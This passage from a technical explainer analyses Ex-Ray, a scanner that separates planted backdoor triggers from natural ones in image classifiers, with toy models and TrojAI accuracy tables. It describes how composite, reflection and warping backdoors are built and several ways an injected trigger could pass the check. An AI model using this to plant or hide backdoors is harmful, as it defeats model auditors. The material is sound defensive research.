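| V picture with natural trigger | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | T |

Exchanging $f_2$ alone swaps both answers, so the smallest mask between V and T is {$f_2$}. $f_1$ also differs between the classes and affects the score, but exchanging it alone changes neither answer. $f_3$ has no effect on the score. $f_4$ has the largest weight but can't separate V from T because it is 0 in both.

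An attacker could use $f_4$ for a backdoor by training the model to give it a large weight and choosing a trigger that switches it on. A victim picture with this trigger differs from the original only in $f_4$, so the mask between them is {$f_4$}, which doesn't overlap with {$f_2$}, the mask between the classes. A natural trigger that switches on $f_2$ gives the mask {$f_2$}. Both triggers change the model's output from V to T, the injected one with a higher score, so the output alone is not enough to tell which trigger was injected.

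Exchanging $f_4$ also works in both directions for the injected trigger. If the original picture receives $f_4$ from the picture with the trigger, the model classifies it as T, and the picture with the trigger goes back to V when it receives the original's $f_4$. K-Arm, by Shen and colleagues, also tests both directions, but it compares the sizes of the triggers. Ex-Ray requires every mask to meet this symmetry condition, and its evidence comes from comparing the masks.

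### Computing the mask

With four features there are only 16 possible masks, and a program can try them all. But the number doubles with each additional feature, so a layer with 512 channels has about $10^{154}$ masks, too many to try. Liu and colleagues therefore let each entry of the mask take any value from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 gives each picture an equal mixture of its own feature map and the other's. In their example from face recognition, a mask might swap the noses completely, leave the eyes alone and mix the mouths half and half, because swapping the noses is not always enough. They call features with a value of 1 "must-differential" and those with a value between 0 and 1 "may-differential".

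As with the pixel mask in Neural Cleanse, the values in between let an optimiser follow gradients. For one pair of pictures, it minimises the loss

$$L_{pair}(x_v, x_t) = \text{sum}(M) + w_1\,ce_1 + w_2\,ce_2$$

The first term is the sum of the mask's entries. The other two measure how badly the mask fails the two conditions. The term $ce_1$ is the cross-entropy loss for the answer V after the T picture has received V's features, and $ce_2$ is the loss for the answer T after the V picture has received T's features. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the required class, so it is near 0 when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls.

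The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ switch between two values during the search. Each is large while its cross-entropy is above a threshold α and small when it is below. As long as a condition fails, the optimiser therefore works mainly on repairing it. Once both conditions hold, it can concentrate on shrinking the mask. The default α is 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the required class. (The preprint's appendix gives 0.8, apparently because it lists the default settings in the wrong order.)

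The mask starts with every entry at 1, where both conditions already hold, and shrinks from there. The four-feature example shows roughly what happens next, if a score just past 0 is taken as enough. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the mask's entries for $f_1$ and $f_2$. The V picture gets a score of $2m_1 + 3m_2 - 2.5$ after the exchange, and the T picture gets the same number with the opposite sign, so both conditions require

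$$2m_1 + 3m_2 > 2.5$$

At first, all four entries shrink together. The entries for $f_3$ and $f_4$ can fall to 0 because exchanging these features changes nothing. Entries $m_1$ and $m_2$ reach the limit when both are 0.5. The penalty for failing a condition then pushes $m_2$ up more strongly than $m_1$, because $f_2$ has the larger weight. So $m_1$ keeps falling while $m_2$ rises, until $m_1$ is 0 and $m_2$ is slightly above 0.83. With α at 0.1, the exchange would have to go further, because just changing the answer is not enough.

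Most mask entries also shrink to 0 in real models. The preprint tracks two masks, one between the classes and one for the trigger, in a clean TrojAI model whose natural trigger resembles the symbol at the centre of the target sign. Both masks start out full and end with a few 1s and some smaller values, and they have much in common throughout.

The optimiser is not guaranteed to find the smallest mask, since it can stop at one that no small change improves. Goyal and colleagues could check a comparable shortcut against an exhaustive search because they looked for only one exchange at a time. The two methods gave identical results in about 80% of cases. A search over hundreds of entries at once is harder to check and probably finds the smallest mask less often.

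Enforcing the conditions exactly seems to matter little. When Liu and colleagues raised α from 0.1 to 2.4 on one set of TrojAI models, the whole scanner's accuracy stayed between 88.0% and 88.6%. At 2.4, the large weight switches off once the required class reaches a probability of only 9%, when the model may still be giving the old answer.

### From two pictures to two sets

A mask computed from one pair of pictures could reflect an incidental difference between them, such as a dark background in one. Ideally, the mask would satisfy both conditions for every pair of a V picture and a T picture. With $m$ pictures in each class, there are $m^2$ pairs and $2m^2$ conditions, so ten pictures per class would mean 100 pairs and 200 conditions.

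Ex-Ray puts both sets in random order and pairs the first picture with the first, the second with the second, and so on. The total loss is

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{m} L_{pair}\big(x_v^{(j)}, x_t^{(j)}\big)$$

where $x_v^{(j)}$ and $x_t^{(j)}$ are the pictures in position $j$. Every picture takes part, but the number of pairs falls from $m^2$ to $m$, or from 100 to 10 in the example. The price is that the mask may fail on combinations that the optimiser didn't use. The search runs for 400 passes over the pairs with Adam, a standard gradient method, at a learning rate of 0.05.

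Each victim picture is paired with its own stamped copy, which differs from it only in the trigger. Pictures from two different classes are paired at random, so a cat and a bird differ in background, lighting and pose as well as class. The mask between the classes should therefore be less precise than the mask for the trigger, especially with few pictures. In round 4 of TrojAI, the organisers supplied only two to five per class.

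Liu and colleagues also checked whether the masks select the intended features. They took the feature maps in the trigger's mask and projected their most active regions back onto the image. For backdoored model #7, the highlighted area matched the purple polygon, and the same maps were never strongly active on clean pictures of either class. For clean model #123, the maps responded to both the natural trigger and the part of the target sign that it resembles. They found similar results in a few other models. This supports the claim that an injected trigger can use features that neither class uses, at least for polygon triggers. A composite trigger, however, consists of features that some ordinary class uses.

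### Why the exchange must work both ways

Liu and colleagues argue that the second condition is not enough by itself. It would find the smallest set of features that makes the model classify V pictures as T when copied into them from T pictures. These would be the strongest features of T, and a natural trigger should contain some of them. But a clean model can also classify a V picture as T because something has weakened the features of V. A patch that covers a distinctive symbol on a traffic sign could do this without resembling another sign.

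Changing the constant in the four-feature example's score from −0.5 to +0.5 shows the problem. A V picture now scores −1.5 and a T picture scores 3.5. If a natural trigger erases $f_1$, the main feature of V, the victim picture's features become (0, 0, 1, 0) and its score rises to 0.5. The model then classifies it as T, even though the trigger has added no feature of T.

The one-sided mask for this trigger is {$f_1$}. The one-sided mask from V to T is {$f_2$}, because slightly more than half of $f_2$ is enough to change the answer, while $f_1$ would need more than three quarters. The two masks have nothing in common, so Ex-Ray would flag a clean model. The other condition corrects this. A T picture that gets $f_2$ from V still scores 0.5 and remains a T. Only when it also gets $f_1$ does the score fall to −1.5. The symmetric mask between the classes is therefore {$f_1$, $f_2$}, which includes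 the feature that the trigger erased. (Partial exchange makes the overlap weaker, since slightly more than a quarter of $f_1$ is sufficient once $f_2$ has moved completely.)

Redundant features are another reason to test both directions. Language model researchers often copy internal activations from one run of a model into another, a method called activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions of copying test different things. Copying activations into a run that lacks some behaviour tests whether they are sufficient to produce it, while overwriting them in a run that has the behaviour tests whether they are necessary to maintain it.

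They illustrate this with two components connected by a logical gate. If either component is enough to produce the output (an OR gate), copying one in will produce it, but removing one has no effect because the other still produces it. If the output needs both (an AND gate), removing one destroys it, but adding only one does nothing. In Ex-Ray, each condition alone can therefore miss one of two relevant features. Suppose T pictures have two features, *a* and *b*, either of which is enough for the answer T, and V pictures have neither. A one-sided mask from V to T needs only one of them and might contain only *a*. A natural trigger that switches on *b* would then look injected. The reverse condition forces both into the mask, because a T picture keeps its label until it has lost *a* and *b*. With an AND gate, both must be in the mask for copying features from T pictures into V pictures to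 produce the answer T.

In clean model #18 from TrojAI round 3, ABS found a natural trigger that moves signs of class 8 to class 3. When Liu and colleagues computed one-sided masks for this model, the mask from V to T and the mask from V to V with the trigger had only one entry in common, so Ex-Ray would probably have flagged the model despite it being clean. They report that the symmetric masks have a lot in common. In their larger comparison, symmetric masks also gave higher accuracy than either one-sided version on most sets of models.

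Model #18 is a less clear example of suppressed features than claimed. The trigger that ABS found looks like the symbol at the centre of the target sign, so it seems to add features of T. It may also cover up features of V, but redundancy in the network could have produced the same mismatch between the masks. The example shows that one-sided masks can differ for a natural trigger, but it doesn't establish the cause.

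Even when an exchange must work in both directions, there may be more than one smallest mask. Suppose that T pictures have three features, that V pictures have none of them, and that the model answers T whenever at least two are present. Exchanging any two features swaps both answers, so there are three equally small masks. If a natural trigger switches on the first and second features, but the optimiser chooses the second and third for the mask between the classes, only half of the trigger's mask will match. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns more generally that a successful exchange in activation patching identifies one sufficient set of components, while other sets may work equally well. It recommends testing both directions as a partial remedy.

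Liu and colleagues accept that the two masks for a natural trigger may have little in common. They attribute this to the random pairing, imperfect optimisation and the small number of clean pictures. In the three-feature example, it could happen even with unlimited pictures and perfect optimisation.

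## Deciding whether an inverted trigger is natural or injected

For each inverted trigger, Ex-Ray compares the mask between the victim class V and the target class T, called $M_1$, with the mask between V pictures with and without the trigger, called $M_2$. Liu and colleagues treat a trigger as natural if

$$\text{sum}(\min(M_1, M_2)) > \beta \cdot \min(\text{sum}(M_1), \text{sum}(M_2))$$

The left side measures the overlap by taking the smaller of the two masks' values for each feature map and summing the results. The right side is the total of the smaller mask multiplied by a threshold β. The default β is 0.8, so the overlap has to be more than 80% of the smaller mask's total.

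The table applies this rule to the four-feature model. The first two rows use masks that exchange whole features, and the last two use masks with partial values, which an optimiser might return.

| $M_1$ | $M_2$ | Overlap | Must exceed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | natural |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | injected |
| (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.8 | natural |
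| (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.2, 0, 0.9) | 0.3 | 0.8 | injected |

In the last row, the masks share 0.1 of $f_1$ and 0.2 of $f_2$, for an overlap of 0.3. $M_1$ sums to 1.0 and $M_2$ to 1.2, so the overlap would have to exceed 0.8 × 1.0. Most of this trigger's effect comes from $f_4$, which does not help separate the classes.

The rule uses the smaller mask because a natural trigger doesn't need every feature of the target class. A junco's beak, without any of the plumage, may be enough to make the model classify a hummingbird as a junco. In their preprint, Liu and colleagues describe this as checking whether the trigger's features are a subset of the differences between the classes. The formula is slightly more lenient, because $M_1$ can also be the smaller mask. If $M_1$ is (0, 1, 0, 0) and $M_2$ is (0, 1, 0, 1), the overlap is 1 and the trigger passes, even though half of its mask lies outside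 the natural difference. An injected trigger that works only together with a real feature of T could therefore pass.

### From one trigger to the whole model

Ex-Ray flags a model if any of its inverted triggers fails the check. If the upstream scanner finds no trigger, there is nothing to compare and the model passes. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend setting the upstream scanner to miss as few backdoors as possible, even if it raises many false alarms, and using Ex-Ray to remove the false alarms afterwards.

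This requires each comparison to be very accurate. ABS produced an average of 8.5 triggers per model in the TrojAI experiments. If a clean model has eight natural triggers, each with an independent 95% chance of passing, the chance that all eight pass is only 66%. Ex-Ray did better than that on the round 2 TrojAI models with polygon triggers, where ABS flagged 218 of the 552 clean models and Ex-Ray cleared 199 (91%) of those. Its mistakes on natural triggers must therefore be rarer than in this calculation, or concentrated in a few models.

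The rule can also flag a backdoored model for the wrong reason. If the attacker's trigger passes but a natural one fails, the model still counts as a true positive. The published counts don't show how often this happened.

A trigger classified as natural can still be harmful. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the TrojAI programme, gives the example of a model that associates cows with grass because its training pictures usually show them together. An attacker could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. Ex-Ray would probably classify it as natural, because grass is one of the features the model uses to recognise cows.

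Knowing whether a trigger is natural or injected helps a defender decide what to do next. Liu and colleagues tried to repair five backdoored and five clean CIFAR-10 models by stamping inverted triggers on victim pictures and training the models to ignore them. In the backdoored models, the average size of the smallest working trigger rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by 1.0 percentage point. In the clean models, it rose only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Ten models is a small sample, but the difference makes sense because a model needs the features that separate cats from dogs and doesn't need an association with an arbitrary patch.

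### A second check for masks that differ by chance

Because even a natural trigger's masks may have little in common, Ex-Ray has a second test, which asks whether each mask can do the other's job. It exchanges the features in $M_2$ between V pictures and T pictures, and the features in $M_1$ between V pictures and the same pictures with the trigger. Writing $X_V$ and $X_T$ for the two sets of clean pictures and $X_V+t$ for the victim pictures with the trigger, the conditions are

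$$\text{Acc}\big(h(g(X_V)\cdot M_2 + g(X_T)\cdot(1-M_2)),\, V\big) > \gamma$$

$$\text{Acc}\big(h(g(X_T)\cdot M_2 + g(X_V)\cdot(1-M_2)),\, T\big) > \gamma$$

$$\text{Acc}\big(h(g(X_V)\cdot M_1 + g(X_V+t)\cdot(1-M_1)),\, V\big) > \gamma$$

$$\text{Acc}\big(h(g(X_V+t)\cdot M_1 + g(X_V)\cdot(1-M_1)),\, T\big) > \gamma$$

Acc is the share of samples that the model assigns to the stated class after the exchange, and γ is 0.8. If all four conditions hold, the trigger counts as natural even when the overlap is too small. An exchange has to work on at least nine pictures when there are ten per class, and on all of them when there are five or fewer, as in round 4 of TrojAI.

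The injected trigger in the four-feature example fails all four conditions. $f_4$ is 0 in both V and T pictures, so exchanging it between them changes nothing. Exchanging $f_2$ between victim pictures with and without the trigger also changes nothing, because the trigger doesn't affect $f_2$.

The check is less reliable at clearing natural triggers. Take the earlier model in which any two of three features produce the answer T. $M_1$ contains the second and third features and $M_2$ contains the first and second, so their overlap is too small. If the trigger switches on all three features, either mask can replace the other, and the second check clears it. But if the trigger switches on only the first two, copying the features in $M_1$ into a clean victim picture adds just the second. The answer is still V, so the fourth condition fails and the natural trigger is misclassified as injected.

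Conversely, an injected trigger may pass as natural if the optimiser leaves both masks too large. Exchanging more features makes it easier to swap the answers, and two masks with every entry at 1 would satisfy the conditions for any trigger that works reliably.

Since the second check can only change a verdict from injected to natural, it reduces both false positives and true positives. On the round 2 polygon models, it cut false positives from 33 to 19 and true positives from 206 to 198. Accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.3%, but that set has twice as many clean models as backdoored ones, so accuracy depends more on the false positive rate than on the miss rate. Youden's J, which weights the two rates equally, fell slightly from 0.687 to 0.683. On the other five sets of TrojAI models, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.0 percentage points and J by 0.002 to 0.027. The check is therefore a modest refinement,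 and the overlap rule accounts for most of the detection performance.

### The Bush family example

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method on a composite backdoor in a face-recognition model. The victim class is George H. W. Bush, and the target class is his son, George W. Bush. When George H. W. Bush appears in a picture with his wife, Barbara Bush, the model classifies the picture as George W. Bush.

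$M_1$ comes from ordinary pictures of the two presidents. Barbara Bush is in neither set, so the features the model uses to recognise her should be about equally weak in both. Exchanging them would have little effect, so the optimiser can drop them from the mask. $M_2$ comes from pictures of the father with and without the trigger. If the trigger supplies Barbara Bush's features, those features change the model's answer, so the mask has to include them.

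The earlier toy model of a composite attack can show this in numbers. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ measure the features of the father, Barbara Bush and the son, and let the logits be

$$z_A = 2a, \qquad z_B = 2b, \qquad z_C = 1.5(a+b) + 2c - 0.5$$

A picture of the father has the features (1, 0, 0) and one of the son has (0, 0, 1). Swapping the model's answers for these pictures requires exchanging $a$ and $c$, so $M_1$ is {$a$, $c$}. A picture of the father with his wife has the features (1, 1, 0). It differs from a picture of him alone only in $b$, so $M_2$ is {$b$}. The masks do not overlap. In a clean model without the link from $a$ and $b$ to $z_C$, a trigger that makes the model classify the father as the son has to weaken $a$ or strengthen $c$, and both features are in $M_1$.

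The masks in the real models looked much like this. In the backdoored model, the trigger's features were quite different from those that separate the two presidents. In a clean model, ABS also found a trigger from father to son, but its features were a subset of the features that naturally separate the two men. Both inverted triggers looked like noise, so a person inspecting them could not have told them apart. This is a good reason to compare features inside the network, though one example isn't enough to establish how reliable the comparison is.

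The family connection may make this a fairly hard case. A son can resemble his mother, and any features he shares with her but not with his father could appear in both masks.

The method also depends on which pattern the search finds. In the toy model, the father's features already raise $z_C$, so a pattern can make the model classify him as the son by adding slightly more than two thirds of $b$ or slightly more than half of $c$. If the search finds the pattern that uses $c$, the inverted trigger resembles the son and passes as natural, even though the model has a backdoor. Requiring every trigger to pass helps because ABS can return several patterns, and only one of them has to use $b$ for the model to fail.

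These features are sometimes visible in the trigger itself. In a CIFAR-10 model with a backdoor that makes it classify a car and an airplane together as a bird, the trigger that ABS found had car-like parts, including wheels. It shared few features with birds, so Ex-Ray classified it as injected. A trigger for the class "dog" in a clean model contained many dog features, so Ex-Ray classified it as natural.

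### Simpler comparisons

Symmetric masks take some effort to compute, so Liu and colleagues tested whether simpler methods could remove ABS's false alarms as well. They tried three kinds:

- **Distances between activations.** The simplest method is the plain distance between feature maps that failed to separate models #7 and #123. A second version gives several such distances, together with the logits, to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The team trained it on half of the models and tested it on the other half.
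- **Attribution.** Four methods, including DeepLift, restrict the distance to the most important 10% of feature maps.
- **One-sided masks.** These are Ex-Ray's own masks with only one of the two exchange conditions.

The table gives the results on the round 2 polygon models. All the methods start from the same ABS alarms, and the J values can be calculated from the counts.

| Filter applied to ABS's alarms | True positives (of 276) | False positives (of 552) | Accuracy | J |
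|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 254 | 218 | 0.710 | 0.53 |
| Distance between activations | 188 | 93 | 0.782 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 192 | 76 | 0.807 | 0.56 |
| Network Dissection (attribution) | 180 | 58 | 0.814 | 0.55 |
| DeepLift (attribution) | 152 | 11 | 0.837 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients (attribution) | 172 | 29 | 0.840 | 0.57 |
| Occlusion (attribution) | 173 | 24 | 0.847 | 0.58 |
| One-sided mask, copying from V to T | 134 | 4 | 0.824 | 0.48 |
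| One-sided mask, copying from T to V | 157 | 19 | 0.833 | 0.53 |
| Ex-Ray | 198 | 19 | 0.883 | 0.68 |

Every filter is more accurate than ABS alone, but two thirds of the models in this set are clean, so a filter can gain accuracy just by clearing many models. Measured by J, the plain distance and one of the one-sided masks do slightly worse than no filter, and the best attribution method gains only about 0.06. Ex-Ray gains 0.16 because it removes over 90% of the false alarms while keeping 78% of the backdoored models that ABS had caught. DeepLift removes even more false alarms but keeps only 60% of those models.

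The results support using symmetric masks, but not quite for the reason Liu and colleagues give. They argue that a mask based only on copying features from T to V would make clean models look backdoored. On these models, the one-sided mask and the full method each produced 19 false positives, but the one-sided mask missed 41 more backdoored models. The explanation fits the polygon models from the next two rounds better. There, the one-sided mask flagged 62 and 82 clean models, compared with 46 and 53 for the full method.

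Ex-Ray also had the highest accuracy on the other five sets of TrojAI models, but its lead over the best alternative was between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.6 here. On 24 ImageNet models, both Ex-Ray and the plain distance made no mistakes. None of these sets contains composite backdoors. The triggers were polygons, other patches, or image filters, so the comparison doesn't measure how much symmetric masks help with composite backdoors, where they are most needed.

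The rule applies to filter triggers as well as patches. For filters, Ex-Ray compares the features before and after applying the filter that ABS finds. The method's public code, PurduePAML's *Exray*, has separate functions for patch and filter triggers.

### Sensitivity to the settings

The threshold β matters more than γ. On the round 2 polygon models, accuracy changed with β as follows:

| β | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
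|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.883 | 0.890 | 0.866 | 0.829 |

A low β lets injected triggers pass, and a high one rejects natural triggers whose masks differ a little. Liu and colleagues call the method stable because accuracy stays near or above 83%, but at either end of the tested range of β it does worse than the occlusion method in the previous table. Its advantage over simpler methods therefore depends on a reasonable choice of β. The default of 0.8 isn't the best value for these models, which suggests that they didn't choose it to fit them. Berta and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.8 in their test of the method. Changing γ from 0.7 to 0.95 changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

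Changing the layer mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. On the round 2 polygon models, the default second-last convolutional layer gave 198 true positives and 19 false positives. A middle layer gave 215 and 54, with almost the same J. The last convolutional layer gave only 141 and 6, perhaps because features so close to the output already resemble those of T whenever the model is about to predict T, whatever the cause. The second-last layer was the most accurate on four of the six TrojAI sets. A middle layer did slightly better on the round 3 polygon models, and the last layer did slightly better on the round 3 filter models.

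The upstream scanner's limit on trigger size had a less predictable effect:

| Size limit in pixels | Round 2 accuracy | Round 3 accuracy | Round 4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.836 |
| 1,200 | 0.876 | 0.847 | 0.859 |
| 1,600 | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.827 |

For polygon triggers in round 2, raising the size limit from 900 to 1,600 pixels added 12 true positives but also 27 false positives, so Ex-Ray doesn't remove all the false positives that a larger search adds. The best limit for these triggers was different in each round, and the main results use the best one each time: 900, 1,600 and 1,200 pixels. Liu and colleagues chose these limits after looking at how ABS performed on the same models. A user with a single unfamiliar model couldn't do this, so their accuracy could be up to about three percentage points lower.

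The tested range also stops well short of what composite attacks require, since the team set the limit for those attacks to half of the input.

### Running time

Ex-Ray took about 12 seconds per trigger and 95 seconds per TrojAI model, on top of the 337 seconds ABS needed to find the triggers. The whole scan took a little over seven minutes per model. Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as powerful but computationally intensive. Here, the feature comparison added less than a third to its running time.

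The comparison is fast mainly because ABS passes on so few triggers. ABS considers only the three most likely target classes for each victim class and discards triggers that are too large. Ex-Ray's running time grows in proportion to the number of triggers it receives. A 23-class model has 506 ordered class pairs, so if an upstream scanner supplied one trigger per pair, the comparisons alone would take about 1.7 hours at the same speed.

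## Detection accuracy reported by the method's authors

For their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues tested Ex-Ray on 4,246 models, about half of them backdoored. Of the 4,246 models, 3,840 came from the TrojAI competition, where the triggers were polygons and image filters. Only 200 were used to test Ex-Ray on composite attacks.

### Composite attacks

The composite test used five datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, and faces from YouTube videos. For each dataset, the team trained 20 backdoored models with Lin and colleagues' published code for the attack and added 20 clean models. They scanned all 40 with ABS alone and then with ABS followed by Ex-Ray.

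| Dataset | ABS: backdoored models caught (of 20) | ABS: clean models flagged (of 20) | ABS: accuracy | With Ex-Ray: caught | With Ex-Ray: flagged | With Ex-Ray: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12 | 0.60 | 18 | 3 | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12 | 9 | 0.58 | 19 | 6 | 0.83 |
| SVHN | 15 | 7 | 0.70 | 19 | 4 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 13 | 0.58 | 17 | 3 | 0.85 |
| YouTube faces | 12 | 4 | 0.70 | 19 | 5 | 0.85 |

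Testing only 40 models leaves considerable uncertainty about the method's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Ex-Ray detected 17 of 20 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 20 clean ones. It therefore classified 34 of the 40 models correctly, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 0.71 to 0.93 (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The detection rate for backdoored models is based on only 20 models, so its interval is wider, from 0.64 to 0.95. The best and worst datasets differ by two correct classifications, which is too few to suggest that composite backdoors are harder to detect with images of clothes than with images of digits.

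Across all five datasets, Ex-Ray detected 92 of the 100 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 21 of the 100 clean ones, for an accuracy of 0.855 and a Youden's J of 0.71. ABS alone detected 71 and wrongly flagged 45, for an accuracy of 0.63. If the 200 models are treated as independent, the confidence intervals for accuracy are about 0.80 to 0.90 for Ex-Ray and 0.56 to 0.69 for ABS, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

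Ex-Ray started as a filter for false alarms, but it also missed fewer backdoors than ABS alone because the two scans used different limits on trigger size. ABS alone needed a limit strict enough for some clean models to pass. When the team used Ex-Ray to decide which models had backdoors, they could let ABS search for patterns covering up to half of the picture.

In their later evaluation, Liu and colleagues gave ABS alone the limit that produced its best results, which a real user could not know in advance. This makes the comparison harder for Ex-Ray than in their 2021 preprint, where ABS had the same generous limit with and without Ex-Ray and flagged every model. Ex-Ray raised accuracy from 0.20 to 0.84 in the preprint, but nobody would use ABS alone with that limit, so the later gain on CIFAR-10, from 0.58 to 0.85, is more informative.

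Using the attack's own code ensures that the backdoors match those Lin and colleagues described, but it also limits their variety. Yingqi Liu and Xiangyu Zhang helped create both the attack and Ex-Ray, so the Ex-Ray team knew the attack very well. The team did not report testing triggers made of three or four classes, although Lin and colleagues had found that these work nearly as well as pairs. The results are good evidence about composite backdoors made in the standard way but weaker evidence about others.

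The false positives also matter more in practice than in a collection where half of the models are backdoored. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a composite backdoor. At the pooled rates, Ex-Ray would flag about 9 of them and about 208 clean models, so only 4% of the flagged models would be backdoored. A buyer could use the scan to decide which models to examine further, but not which ones to throw away.

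Four other detectors did worse than Ex-Ray on the same kind of CIFAR-10 models. Meta-Neural Analysis, which trains a classifier on many clean and backdoored models, came closest with an accuracy of 0.73. DeepInspect, NeuronInspect and TABOR give each model an anomaly score. Liu and colleagues chose the best threshold for each detector, but the three accuracies were still only between 0.53 and 0.60. DeepInspect flagged 39 of the 40 models, while NeuronInspect and TABOR flagged no clean models but detected only four and three of the 20 backdoored ones. Ex-Ray clearly did better than these three, but it classified only five more models correctly than Meta-Neural Analysis.

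### Reflections, hidden triggers and warped pictures

The team also tested four attacks that don't rely on a small visible patch:

- **Reflection.** The attacker blends a second picture into the first, as if the photographer had stood behind a pane of glass. The reflection can be sharp, out of focus, or doubled (a "ghost effect").
- **Hidden trigger.** The attacker slightly alters correctly labelled pictures of the target class so that, inside the network, they resemble pictures with the trigger. The trigger never appears in the training data.
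- **WaNet.** The trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture.
- **Input-aware.** The trigger is different for every picture.

| Attack | Models per test (backdoored + clean) | Size limit with Ex-Ray | Accuracy, ABS alone | Accuracy, with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection, CIFAR-10 | 20 + 20 | 25% of the picture | 0.55–0.65 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Reflection, ImageNet | 17 + 17 | 25% | 0.59–0.68 | 0.80–0.85 |
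| Hidden trigger, ImageNet | 17 + 17 | 4,000 pixels | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 20 + 20 | 12.5% | not reported | 0.825 |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 20 + 20 | 12.5% | not reported | 0.875 |

The ranges for reflection cover its three versions. The WaNet counts add up to 41 models instead of 40, so the WaNet accuracy could be slightly off.

Some inverted triggers look the way the method predicts. One model classifies other pictures as airplanes when the reflection of a triangular sign is added to them. The trigger that ABS recovered from this model had triangular features and little in common with an airplane. In a model with a hidden trigger for the class "terrier", the recovered pattern had no terrier features. A clean ImageNet model had a natural trigger for the class "jeans" whose centre looked like a pair of trousers.

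The tests provide less evidence than their number suggests. The reflection experiment used 148 models, 111 of them backdoored, so it must have used the same 37 clean models for all three versions of the attack. Its six accuracy figures therefore provide little more evidence about false positives than two would. In every test on the 17 clean ImageNet models, Ex-Ray raised three false alarms.

The size limit also changed with the attack, which is a bigger concern. It was half of the picture for composite triggers, a quarter for reflections and an eighth for WaNet and input-aware triggers. For hidden triggers it was 4,000 pixels, and according to the preprint this attack needs slightly less than that, 3,600 pixels (60×60), to work well on ImageNet. A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so they would have to choose one limit for all of them or scan several times and accept the false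 alarms from each scan.

A defender who doesn't know the type of attack would naturally choose the largest limit. On clean CIFAR-10 models, this might have added few false alarms, since Ex-Ray wrongly flagged 3 of 20 with a limit of half the picture, 3 or 4 with a quarter, and 2 with an eighth. The effect on missed backdoors is harder to predict, because a larger search can more easily end at a pattern that resembles the target class and passes as natural. Liu and colleagues did not report a run with one limit for all attacks, so the accuracies in the table apply to a defender who has guessed the type of attack correctly.

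### The TrojAI competition

TrojAI, a programme that started in 2020, provides much larger samples, but they don't include composite triggers. In each round, the organisers released a labelled training set of models and kept a separate test set secret. Reese and colleagues report that teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the US standards institute NIST ran on its own machines without internet access. The scores appeared on a public leaderboard, and teams could improve their detectors and resubmit them, which IARPA calls iterative development.

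The models in rounds 2 to 4 classify synthetic traffic signs. Each sign is a coloured shape with a symbol at its centre, placed in front of a street scene, with random changes in position, lighting, blur and weather. Half of the models are backdoored. The trigger is either a single-colour polygon on the sign or an Instagram-style filter that changes the colours of the whole picture. A polygon trigger may work only on signs of one class. The organisers also put polygons on other signs without changing their labels, so that the model could not assign every sign with a polygon to the target class.

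Each round was difficult in a different way. Round 2 had 1,104 training models in 22 network architectures, and many pairs of signs were so similar that small natural triggers existed between them. In round 3, the organisers therefore introduced adversarial training, in which a model also learns from pictures altered to mislead it. This pushes the classes apart and makes natural triggers rarer. In round 4, some triggers worked only at a certain position on the sign, a model could have several backdoors, and teams had two to five clean pictures per class instead of 10 to 20.

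The polygons planted in round 2 ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. ABS flagged 218 of the 552 clean models with a size limit of 900 pixels, and over 400 with a limit of 3,200. Even at 900 pixels, it caught 254 of the 276 models with polygon triggers, probably because part of a large trigger often activates the backdoor. Some of those models may also have been caught through a natural trigger. False alarms were worst in round 4, where ABS flagged 355 of 504 clean models at a limit of 1,200 pixels. It had so few pictures that it could easily find patterns that happened to work on all of them.

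The next table shows how Ex-Ray changed the results on the training sets. Polygon and filter triggers have separate rows because ABS searches for them differently, but both rows for a round use the same clean models.

| Set of models | Clean models flagged, ABS → with Ex-Ray | Backdoored models caught, ABS → with Ex-Ray | Accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 218 → 19 of 552 | 254 → 198 of 276 | 0.71 → 0.88 | 0.53 → 0.68 |
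| Round 2, filters | 293 → 32 of 552 | 260 → 204 of 276 | 0.63 → 0.87 | 0.41 → 0.68 |
| Round 3, polygons | 208 → 46 of 504 | 235 → 200 of 252 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.52 → 0.70 |
| Round 3, filters | 334 → 39 of 504 | 213 → 149 of 252 | 0.53 → 0.81 | 0.18 → 0.51 |
| Round 4, polygons | 355 → 53 of 504 | 137 → 105 of 143 | 0.44 → 0.86 | 0.25 → 0.63 |
| Round 4, filters | 376 → 46 of 504 | 331 → 242 of 361 | 0.53 → 0.81 | 0.17 → 0.58 |
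| ImageNet, patches | 7 → 0 of 17 | 7 → 7 of 7 | 0.71 → 1.00 | 0.59 → 1.00 |

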